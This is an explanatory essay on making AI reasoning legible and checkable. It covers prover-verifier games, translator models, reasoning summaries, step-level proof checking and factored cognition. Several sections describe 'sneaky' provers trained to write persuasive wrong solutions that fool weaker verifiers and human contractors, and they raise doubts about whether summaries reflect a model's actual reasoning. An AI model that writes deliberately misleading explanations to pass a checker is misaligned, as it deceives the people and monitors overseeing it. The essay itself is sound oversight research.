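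A second reward followed the theory more closely but worked worse. Under it, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the sneaky prover by its style and so did not need to find the mistakes in its solutions.

Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning. Its new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the training data for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and they never train on the same problems.

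### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria of this game correspond to complete and sound pairs of prover and verifier. In such an equilibrium, the verifier commits to a rule, the prover gives its best response, and neither can gain by changing.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the verifier gave some incorrect solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover would then gain by writing that solution, so it cannot have been giving its best response. Suppose instead that the helpful prover got a problem wrong. The first condition on the reward means that any correct solution would earn it more, whatever score the verifier gave.

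The theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, including one that solves every problem. It also assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and the proof takes for granted that an error-free verifier is available. Real models are more limited, and nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium.

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee readable solutions. A verifier could be complete and sound by solving every problem itself and checking only the final answer, and the prover could then write nonsense in the rest of the solution. The pressure to write clearly has to come from the verifier's weakness, which the proof does not use.

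Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that the equivalence Anil and colleagues proved can fail without restrictions on the two models' strategies. They restore it by letting the models exchange several messages and by scoring both on their worst cases. Worst-case scoring matters because training normally minimizes average error, which can leave a verifier that performs well overall but always fails on a few inputs.

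### The 2024 experiment

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math word problems. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The solver has to find the father's age, which is 45.

In the first experiment, a prover trained only for correct answers became more accurate, but its solutions got longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right.

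To measure how much optimization had hurt people's ability to judge solutions, the researchers tested 75 human contractors. They had at most 45 seconds per solution and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. Each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and had to judge the whole solution rather than just its answer. The study collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

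Checkability training, the researchers' name for their version of the game, largely fixed this. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model, which was less accurate but easy to follow, having learned from mathematics written by people. The experiment's most important result is that the improvement carried over from a small model to people without any human rating solutions for clarity during training.

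The checkable prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee put their accuracy on the benchmark at about 60% and about 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training for correctness alone.

Nobody knows how much of the tax is unavoidable. Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may be too pessimistic because the prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to present it. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to write up the result.

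Kim and Lee later ran a similar game on small open models and found a larger loss of accuracy. Their solver trained only for correctness reached 57.0%, while a prover trained in the game reached 22.3%, up from 9.6% for the untrained model. They note that their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the loss.

### How weak the verifier should be

The verifier in the main experiment used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went much the same way with verifiers that used up to about a sixtieth.

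With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions stopped making sense. When asked the age of Shawna's father, one prover trained this way began with a string of sentences about defining "useful concepts" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. A verifier that weak may be unable to check the mathematics, so its scores reward something other than correct solutions.

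Training also failed, in a different way, when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became good at solving the problems, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. They could not rule out that better training settings would have made training work with both the smallest and the largest verifiers.

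These results make the method hard to apply to people. A developer can try verifiers of several sizes, but nobody knows which size would match a particular reader, and a physicist and a patient reading the same medical argument would need different verifiers. As provers get stronger, a person may also become like the verifier that was too weak to help.

### How many accepted solutions are right

A user who relies on a checker mostly wants to know how likely an accepted solution is to be right. This depends on the solver as well as the checker. Let *p* be the share of the solver's solutions that are right, *a* the share of right solutions the checker accepts, and *b* the share of wrong ones it accepts. Then:

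share of accepted solutions that are right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose a hypothetical solver produces 1,000 solutions, of which 600 are right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts 540 right solutions and 80 wrong ones, so 87% of what it accepts is right. If the wrong solutions become persuasive enough that the checker accepts 60% of them, it accepts 240 wrong solutions, and only 69% of what it accepts is right. A user who tracked only the solver's accuracy and the share of right solutions accepted would miss this drop, because neither has changed.

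The same formula shows when the legibility tax is worthwhile. Suppose a second solver is right 80% of the time but is harder to check. If the checker still accepts 90% of its right solutions, it can accept as many as 53% of the wrong ones before the share of accepted solutions that are right falls to 87%. The second solver also yields 720 accepted right solutions instead of 540. A user who wants as many right answers as possible might reasonably prefer the less legible solver.

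But legibility becomes much more valuable if someone may be trying to deceive the user. A deceptive solver can make *p* arbitrarily low, and if *p* is zero, every accepted solution is wrong. The user's only protection then is a low *b*, which soundness requires.

### Whether people can catch the sneaky solutions

The main human study does not test soundness in this demanding sense, because the incorrect solutions contractors saw were mistakes by the helpful prover and the comparison models. The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. They caught a fairly high share of the errors at first, but fewer in later rounds.

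Examples from the paper suggest why. An early sneaky solution calculates the length of an exam with two arithmetic errors, 45 + 90 = 110 and 3 × 60 = 150. A later one calculates how much paint two flatmates need. It correctly adds the areas of three rooms to get 1,150 square feet, but then divides by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concludes that they need four gallons when three would be enough. The remaining steps follow correctly from that mistake, and the flatmates end up paying 100 dollars each instead of 75.

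Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed". It ran for about a month, and the contractors saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice should have made them better at spotting errors, hiding some of the decline, while fatigue would have exaggerated it. The pilot is too small and confounded to show how large the effect is, but the later examples are harder to catch.

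The researchers see this as more evidence that what works on a small verifier also works on people. That seems right, but it is also a problem, because the game makes the verifier harder to fool by retraining it on each new batch of tricks, while human readers get no such training. The game also leaves the developer with a model trained to write convincing errors. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training strong models to mislead weaker ones could lead to the manipulation of people.

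Other features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about hard problems. Grade-school mathematics has standard methods, and the contractors could often have solved the problems unaided. The training required a known answer to every problem, but people most need an explanation when they don't know the answer. The study measured legibility only by how accurately people judged solutions in 45 seconds. Nobody asked the contractors to solve a new problem, so the results don't show whether they could apply what they read elsewhere.

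The results also don't measure process faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues write that legibility makes it possible to verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". A prover could find an answer by one method, present another, and still earn the game's full reward if the method it presented was correct and convincing. Being able to ignore the prover's reasoning helps someone who only wants to know whether to rely on an answer, but not someone investigating the system itself.

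### Harder problems and stronger models

Hammond and Adam-Day later tried parts of the method on a harder task, checking computer programs for bugs. A model had inserted a subtle bug in half of the programs. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The best versions of the game improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of that gain may come from how they trained the lone verifier, which did much better under a modified procedure.

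In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write olympiad-level proofs without relying on known answers, since proof problems often have no final answer to compare. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had fatal flaws. The researchers trained a verifier to predict these scores and list each proof's faults, then used its scores to reward the proof-writing model.

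At first the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it cited. The team trained another model to check whether the faults were real. By the last two rounds of training, automatic labels had entirely replaced human ones. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

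This reward covers the argument as well as the result, so it comes much closer to step validity than the 2024 experiment did. But the system has no sneaky role, and its verifier is no weaker than its prover, with one model doing both jobs in the end. Mathematicians confirmed that the best proofs were right, but Shao and colleagues did not test whether training made proofs easier to follow, and the 2024 results for equal-sized models give little reason to expect that it did.

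Formal proof is another source of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes using Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then training verifiers on the labels. These verifiers beat ones trained on a well-known set of human labels on four of five benchmarks. The incorrect steps were all mistakes by Claude models, so they may not cover the errors a deliberately misleading prover would make.

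Training for correctness doesn't reliably produce text that weaker models can use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* gives small models growing portions of a stronger model's written reasoning and records how often they reach the right answer. Across twelve open models, a model's accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with how much its reasoning helped the small ones. The most accurate model ranked second to last on this measure, but the third most accurate ranked first, so a capable model's reasoning can still be useful to a weaker one.

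### Questioning the prover

Some recent work skips this training and has the verifier question the prover instead. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends an answer with three to five separate claims, and another challenges the claim that looks weakest. The study compared answers that the prover kept and the verifier accepted with all the others, using two sets of expert-level questions, GPQA Diamond in the sciences and the broader and harder Humanity's Last Exam.

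| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Share accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
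| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

In the last row, the answers the verifier accepted were less likely to be right than the ones it did not accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognized and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. The same two models had done well on the easier questions, so a checker that helps on one set of problems can mislead on another. A user would not know this was happening without already having some of the correct answers.

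Questioning also did not beat the simpler method of asking Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and keeping only the answers on which all eight attempts agreed. Those answers were right 91.5% of the time and covered 72% of the questions. That method took more computation and gives the user no argument to examine.

The classical theory of interactive proofs does not allow for the mistakes people make while checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what can still be guaranteed despite these mistakes. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

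If each check exposes a false claim half the time, and a person never passes an exposed claim but wrongly fails a true one in one check out of twenty, then after five checks a false claim has a 3% chance of surviving and a true one has a 77% chance. After ten, the chances are 0.1% and 60%. More checking improves soundness but reduces completeness, and fewer checks are useful when the reader is tired or inexpert. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea only with language models in both roles, so the error rates of real readers have yet to be measured.

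## Using a second model to rewrite a finished solution

To avoid the legibility tax, Kim and Lee built a new version of the prover-verifier game in which one model solves the problem however it can and another rewrites the solution. AI companies already do something similar when they show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

### A solver, a translator and a verifier

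Kim and Lee first train a solver only to get right answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The translator must give the same final answer as the solver, even if that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee call this requirement faithfulness, but it covers only the final answer, so "answer preservation" describes it better.

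Half the time, the translator receives different instructions and plays the sneaky role from the 2024 game. It then also receives the right answer, so that it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem. The verifier learns from solutions written in both roles.

Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, a translator and verifier are in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the pair is complete and sound. The argument resembles the one for the 2024 game, but also shows that a translator that changed the solver's answer could earn more by restoring it, because the reward ranks keeping the answer above being convincing.

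The theorem doesn't guarantee correct answers. If the solver is wrong, the translator restates the wrong answer and the verifier gives it a score of zero. This would help readers, because the score would warn them of every mistake.

### How the reward treats a wrong answer

In the theory, a more convincing translation always earns a higher reward. When the solver is wrong, the translator's honest role therefore also means fooling the verifier. Kim and Lee changed this in their training reward.

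They generate four translations of each solution and compare the verifier's scores within the group. Let *v*′ be the number of standard deviations by which a translation's score (converted to log-odds) exceeds the group's average, and let *c* be 1 if the solver's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the honest role, a translation that keeps the solver's answer and scores above average gets

reward = (2*c* − 1) × *v*′.

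This equals *v*′ when the solver is right and −*v*′ when it is wrong. A translation gets −2 if it changes the answer or scores at or below average.

Suppose four translations of the same solution all keep its answer, and have the following scores:

| *v*′ | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.6 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.2 | −2 | −2 |

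When the solver is wrong, the most convincing translation gets a lower reward than the mildly convincing one, as Kim and Lee intended, but the two least convincing translations get the lowest rewards. Because *v*′ can never reach 2 in a group of four, even a very persuasive defence of a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a translation that makes the error obvious. The sign change therefore discourages the translator from overselling wrong answers but doesn't reward it for exposing them.

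The sign change also means that the theorem does not cover the experiment, because the theorem assumes that more convincing translations receive higher rewards. The translator's only inputs are the problem and the solution, not *c*, so it can learn to be less convincing about wrong answers only if it can detect from those inputs that the answer is wrong.

### Accuracy without the tax

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from 2023, as both solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They trained the three over eight rounds on 16,000 school arithmetic problems, half for the verifier and half for the other two. On 1,024 test problems, the translated solutions scored 56.9%, about one problem short of the solver's 57.0%, while a single model trained the older way scored 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

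The translator's accuracy owes much to its instructions, which include the solver's final answer and require it to end with that answer. A program that copied the answer and explained nothing would have scored 57.0%. The comparison with the single model's 22.3% also makes the new method look better than it should. The single model could not reason before it wrote, and it trained for only four rounds because in the fourth its sneaky version could no longer match the helpful version's scores.

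The experiment shows that a translator can avoid the tax, but it gives only indirect evidence that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee also observed that translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test any human readers.

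### The right answer for the wrong reason

Requiring a rewrite to keep the original answer is much weaker than requiring its steps to be valid. Suppose a solver simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing the top and bottom by 16. The second model could instead explain that we cross out the 6s, leaving 1/4. The answer is still right, but the step is invalid. A reader who applied the same rule to 12/24 would cross out the 2s and get 1/4 instead of 1/2.

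Suppose the solver itself simplifies 12/24 incorrectly. Its text gives both 4 and 2 as possible values of 24 ÷ 12, then uses 4 and concludes that the answer is 1/4. A translator could tidy this into "12 ÷ 12 = 1 and 24 ÷ 12 = 4, so the answer is 1/4." This translation also keeps the solver's answer, but removes the only sign of doubt. Both translations would pass a test of whether the answer was preserved, even though both contain an invalid step.

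One of Kim and Lee's samples shows a milder version of the problem. Readers borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver has to find the total. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's version states that yesterday's number was 42, calculates today's 126, and then gives the answer as 168. It leaves out the addition, although the instructions asked for every step. The sneaky translator's version contains the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. The only real difference between the honest explanation and the deceptive one is the final number, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which is right.

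Readers can easily add 42 and 126, so the missing step does little harm here. But the reward wouldn't stop a translator from dropping a step the reader couldn't fill in, as long as the verifier still gave the text a high score.

Strong models also produce right answers with faulty reasons, which a second model could carry over into its rewrite. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. Most of these errors were harmless because the model had repaired them, they concerned a side remark, or the answer didn't depend on them. In two cases, the argument for the right answer failed. One question asked which way a mute on a violin's bridge shifts a resonance frequency. The model answered "down", which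 is correct because the mute adds mass, but it argued that the amplitude would fall, not the frequency.

Yeadon and colleagues then had eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, look for errors in the solutions, with and without the correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, giving the models the correct answer raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right but a step was false, the share fell by 8 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

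The researchers also told seven of these checkers that a solution's wrong answer was correct. In 177 cases, a checker working without any answer had already identified exactly where the solution first went wrong. When told that the wrong answer was right, the checkers accepted the solution in 98 of those cases. The checkers were models, so people may behave differently, but the result is a reason for concern about any explanation whose reader already trusts the answer. It also suggests that a verifier trained on final answers could learn to judge the answer and largely ignore the argument.

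### Where the known answers come from

Like the 2024 game, this training needs problems with known answers, so it can't use open problems. Kim and Lee use the answers to train the solver and the verifier, to tell the sneaky translator what to avoid, and to set the sign of the honest translator's reward.

Once trained, the translator doesn't need known answers, so a developer could train it on solved problems and then use it on unsolved ones. We don't know whether what it learned would transfer, because Kim and Lee tested it only on the kind of arithmetic it had trained on. The verifier's scores would also be hardest to trust on problems where nobody could check them.

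Known answers can be wrong, too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. In Kim and Lee's game, a wrong label would penalize a translator for convincingly explaining a correct solution and train the verifier to reject that solution.

### Summaries of hidden reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the full written reasoning of their main models. They offer summaries instead, which are probably the most widely used rewrites of machine reasoning. The companies explain how the summaries work in their developer guides.

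According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model from the one that did the reasoning writes the summary. The reasoning model never receives the summary, so it can't correct it. No setting returns the original text. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers get even the summary only if they ask for it, though they pay for the full reasoning either way. Anthropic says summaries preserve the key ideas and prevent misuse.

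OpenAI also supplies summaries only on request, and has "concise" and "detailed" summarizers. Its guide includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary uses more than seventy words to describe a plan for a short answer, and mentions that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm. The answer is a single sentence without that hint. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether the model considered adding the hint and decided against it, or the summarizer added the idea as filler.

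Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its summaries as condensed versions of the model's "raw thoughts". By default, Google returns only the final output. The guide's Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*, notes that some content, such as images, may have no text summary even when summaries are switched on. Google nevertheless recommends reading summaries to find out how a model arrived at an unexpected result. That works only if the summary matches the written reasoning and the written reasoning matches what the model did.

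VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers objected when Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" because it didn't affect the model's performance, and said that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. Both points may be true, but neither helps a developer who was using the reasoning to find a mistake.

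Summarizing can change how reliable reasoning looks. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary may leave out the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that readers need to judge how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. If a company then turns the summary into an explanation for users, it may optimize the text for clarity or persuasion and lose more of this information. The paper leaves measuring these losses to future work.

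Little direct evidence exists on how accurate the companies' summaries are. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that fuller reasoning from commercial models was qualitatively more detailed than the companies' summaries. Any summary leaves out detail, so this finding doesn't settle whether the summaries are accurate. The companies have both the full reasoning and the summaries, so they could measure accuracy directly. Outside researchers could test summarizers on open models, whose reasoning anyone can read, but the results might not apply to the companies' systems.

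### Changing the words and keeping the calculations

Any rewrite leaves out or adds something, so it helps to know which parts of the reasoning matter. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, investigated this by changing the wording of solutions while keeping the calculations the same.

The researchers started with a model's solution and drew a graph of its calculations, such as 12 + 8 = 20, with links showing which results fed into later ones. A model then wrote short and long versions of the solution. Two automatic checks, one using the graph and the other using a language model as judge, tested whether each version still contained the same reasoning. Finally, the researchers replaced the numbers with placeholders, so that the answer couldn't be copied, and gave each version to a model to finish. If only the calculations mattered, the long and short versions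 should have worked equally well.

The long versions did slightly better, scoring higher on at least one of the two checks in 25 of the 32 combinations of eight problem sets and four models. The gain was typically between 1 and 4 percentage points when the language model judged equivalence, and many of the individual differences could be due to chance. Gains were three to four times as large on the graph-based check, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers judge whether two texts say the same thing.

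Extra length alone did not produce the gain. In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid padded short versions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, accuracy stayed close to that of the unpadded versions, while a fuller explanation about as long as the padded text scored 2 to 25 points higher. When the researchers removed numbers more aggressively, the long versions' advantage roughly tripled on four sets of arithmetic problems. A terse calculation has almost no content left without its numbers, but a wordier one still describes the objects and how they relate. Wang and Reid treat this as a stress test because models rarely see text with so much missing.

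The choice of rewriting model also made a difference. On one set of school arithmetic problems, the small model OLMo-2-7B gained 0.6 points from its own longer rewrites and 4.1 points from a stronger model's rewrites. The stronger model's rewrites also tended to be longer, so better prose may not explain the whole difference.

A model may respond oddly to text it would never have written, so Wang and Reid also ran a test without any rewriting. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired short and long solutions in which the same model followed the same plan. For most models trained to reason, the longer solution was no more likely to be right. In the models where length did help, mainly a family released by DeepSeek, the useful extra text tended to be where the model checked a result or tried it out in the original problem. Restating and elaborating never distinguished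 correct solutions from incorrect ones.

This gives developers some guidance on what a translator should cut. It can probably remove repetition with little harm, but it should be careful about cutting passages in which the solver tests its own work. Summarizers may drop those passages because checking often looks like hesitation. The two goals can also conflict, since backtracking makes a text harder to follow. One reasonable compromise is to remove the abandoned approaches and keep the checks that the final answer passed.

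This guidance is tentative because all the readers in these experiments were language models. The experiments measured whether a text helped a model reach the right answer, while a person reading an explanation usually has the answer already and wants to know whether to believe it. Checks might be even more useful to that person, since they show what to test. On questions that called for common sense, longer explanations made two of the four model families less accurate.

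## Breaking an argument into small steps and checking each one

A rewritten solution can keep the right answer and still contain a false step, so someone has to check the steps as well as the answer. The usual method is to split the argument into pieces small enough for a person to judge one at a time. This makes checking easier, but a person can still approve every piece of a bad argument.

### Steps that open into smaller steps

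Psychologists' estimates of how many items people can hold in mind at once range from about four to seven. But an item can be large if it is familiar. The Mean Value Theorem is one item to a mathematician and half a page of new material to a student, so no single step size suits every reader.

In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport describes a proof format that lets readers choose the size of the steps. Every step has a number and its own proof, which the reader can open or leave closed. That proof can also consist of numbered steps, and a writer could continue this way down to the axioms.

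Lamport's example, from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook, is a proof that if a function *f* has a positive slope everywhere on an interval, then *f* increases on that interval. The four-sentence proof takes two points *a* < *b* and uses the Mean Value Theorem to find a point between them where the slope equals (*f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*))/(*b* − *a*). The slope is positive, so *f*(*b*) > *f*(*a*).

Numbering the steps exposed two gaps. First, the proof begins by choosing two points in an interval, but Spivak's definition allows an interval to contain one point or none. The proof should have begun by saying that it is enough to assume two such points and show *f*(*b*) > *f*(*a*). This would also have shown students why the last line proves the theorem. Lamport requires every proof to end by reaching its stated goal, so a writer cannot leave this link out. Second, the proof uses the Mean Value Theorem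 without showing that the function is continuous, as the theorem requires. Spivak had proved the necessary fact 36 pages earlier but did not mention it, and Lamport supplies it by splitting the second step into three smaller ones.

A referee found one of Lamport's long structured proofs tedious and complained that it did not separate routine manipulations from surprising ideas. Lamport suggests adding a short sketch of the idea at any level of the proof. Another referee thought the format might be the only way to make a long proof both detailed and readable. Lamport bases his case for the format on twenty years of experience, not on a trial with readers, and admits that using it is not enough to find errors. For example, one mathematician looked for a known error in a topology textbook by writing a structured proof, but missed it until he typed the proof up for Lamport.

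### Steps that carry their own context

When different people or models check different steps, each step must include everything its checker needs. A line such as "*a* = *b*" means nothing alone, so *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) judges each step together with the context that gives its symbols meaning. It does not break proofs down into single logical inferences, because the text would become enormously long and the checking model would perform worse.

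*FaithSieve* (2026) uses a format borrowed from the proof assistant Lean. A language model rewrites a proof as a tree in which each node lists the assumptions available at that point and the goal still to prove. If the proof has separate cases for even and odd values of *m*, the node splits into two, one with "*m* is even" among its assumptions and the other with "*m* is odd". A checker can then judge the move from one node to the next without reading the rest of the proof.

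*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a similar procedure. One model rewrites a proof as separate modules and compares the rewrite with the original. Another model checks each module on its own, and a third turns the error reports into a verdict. The process runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one attempted solution to a 2024 olympiad problem, an early lemma shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma cites this as if it meant all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {3, −5} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker caught the mistake because the module included what the earlier lemma had established. A reader who saw only "by the earlier lemma, all the numbers have the same sign" would have had no reason to object.

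### How errors add up

If an argument needs all *n* of its steps, and each step is independently right with probability *p*, the whole argument is right with probability *p*ⁿ. A check that catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors raises the chance that a step is right to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). With *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, that chance is 0.999.

| Steps | Chance that all are right, unchecked | Chance with nine errors in ten repaired |
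|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Developers seem to take this problem seriously. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed AI systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The calculation assumes that the check never damages a correct step. A checker that wrongly objects to one correct step in a hundred will object to at least one step in 87% of flawless 200-step arguments, and someone has to deal with each objection. The calculation also covers only the written steps, so an argument can fail because it omits a necessary assumption even if every step passes the check.

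Real errors are not independent either, which can help or hurt. Suppose nine arguments in ten contain no errors, and in the tenth one step in ten is wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of 200-step arguments now have no errors, instead of 13%. On the other hand, a checker that resembles the solver may miss the same mistakes the solver makes, so *c* could be far below 0.9 for those mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes how a wrong result can stay in an agent's records and mislead several later steps. Someone then has to repair the original step and also find and redo everything built on it.

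### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far step-by-step error correction can go. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

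A separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, made each move. The model saw only the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and has only one rival, the vote picks the right one with probability

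1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of getting all 200 steps right from 13% to 98%. For the full puzzle, a lead of three gives a 34% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of four gives 99%. The model's actual error rate was below 1%, so Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of only three, and the system made every move correctly.

Errors were still not fully independent across votes. The model repeatedly made errors on some positions, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The error rate jumped from around one in a thousand to about one in ten when answers ran past roughly 700 tokens, so the system discarded long or badly formatted answers instead of trying to repair them. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

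The puzzle suits the method unusually well because the next move can be chosen from the current position alone, and only one move is correct. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, so the experiment tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one or divide it into steps.

The result also shows that a correct list of small steps may explain little. Anyone can check a single move at a glance, but nobody would learn the puzzle by reading a million of them. A good explanation describes three steps: moving the top 19 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and moving the 19 back on top of it. A reader who wonders how to move 19 disks can expand that step and find the same three steps for 18, much as in one of Lamport's proofs.

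### Handing the pieces to different people

Most work on splitting up reasoning began as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too large for one person to judge. The underlying idea, which researchers called factored cognition, is to divide a large piece of thinking into many small tasks, each done by a person or model that knows little about the rest.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this approach into a training method called iterated amplification. An expert breaks a question into several smaller ones, has copies of an AI model answer them, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model help the expert with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

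Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computing puzzles, such as finding where an item ends up after up to 64 repeats of the same shuffle. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of solved questions for ordinary training. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers say the experiments don't show whether people could split up interesting real tasks. The trained model also discards the pieces and may reach its answers in a completely different way, in which case the expert's breakdown would not be a faithful account of its process.

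The research organization Ought (2020) tested this approach with people. Someone who had read a film review by Roger Ebert made a true or false claim about it and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another reader added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim was accepted only if every step passed.

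With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, but Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. With a more ordinary setting (the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates had to be above 50%), only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and it was unclear from the data whether two levels worked better than one.

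*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to whole novels. A version of GPT-3 summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. People could judge each piece without reading the novel, which made the training data over fifty times cheaper to collect.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. The full summaries also scored lower than any of the individual pieces. Raters had judged each piece only against its immediate input, so a perfect summary of a mistaken summary could get full marks. The tree of summaries did let readers trace a suspicious claim back to the original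 passage.

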